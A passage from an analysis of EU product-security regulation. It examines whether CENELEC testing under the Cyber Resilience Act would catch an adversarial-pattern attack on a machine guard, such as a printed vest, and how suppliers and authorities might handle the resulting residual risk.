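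Manual penetration testing is the most likely exception. At the third test grade, experienced testers must address every security aspect that might be relevant to the component. A tester who knows about adversarial patterns could test the component with a vest that has one printed on it. CENELEC suggests using general lists of vulnerabilities, such as the OWASP Top Ten for web applications, to guide coverage. A tester who followed only that list would not try this attack.

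Even a tester who found the vulnerability would have no clear standard for passing or failing the component. It fails if a vulnerability poses more than the residual risk acceptable in the component's intended setting, and the supplier writes most of the description of that setting. The supplier might say that the guard is for sites where staff wear approved clothing. This could be a reasonable measure if the bottler enforces it, but the protection would then depend on the plant's dress code rather than on the product.

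The presumption of conformity applies only to the CRA and only within the scope of the standard, and the draft contains a warning that other EU laws may apply. An authority could accept that the controller satisfies the amended Part 4-2 and still find, under machinery law, that the guard is too easy to bypass. For the waterworks cut-off, it could ask for the evidence on adversarial examples that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. To avoid this, a supplier should include the attack in its Part 4-1 risk assessment, test it with physical objects, and record the miss rate in the file that supports its declaration.
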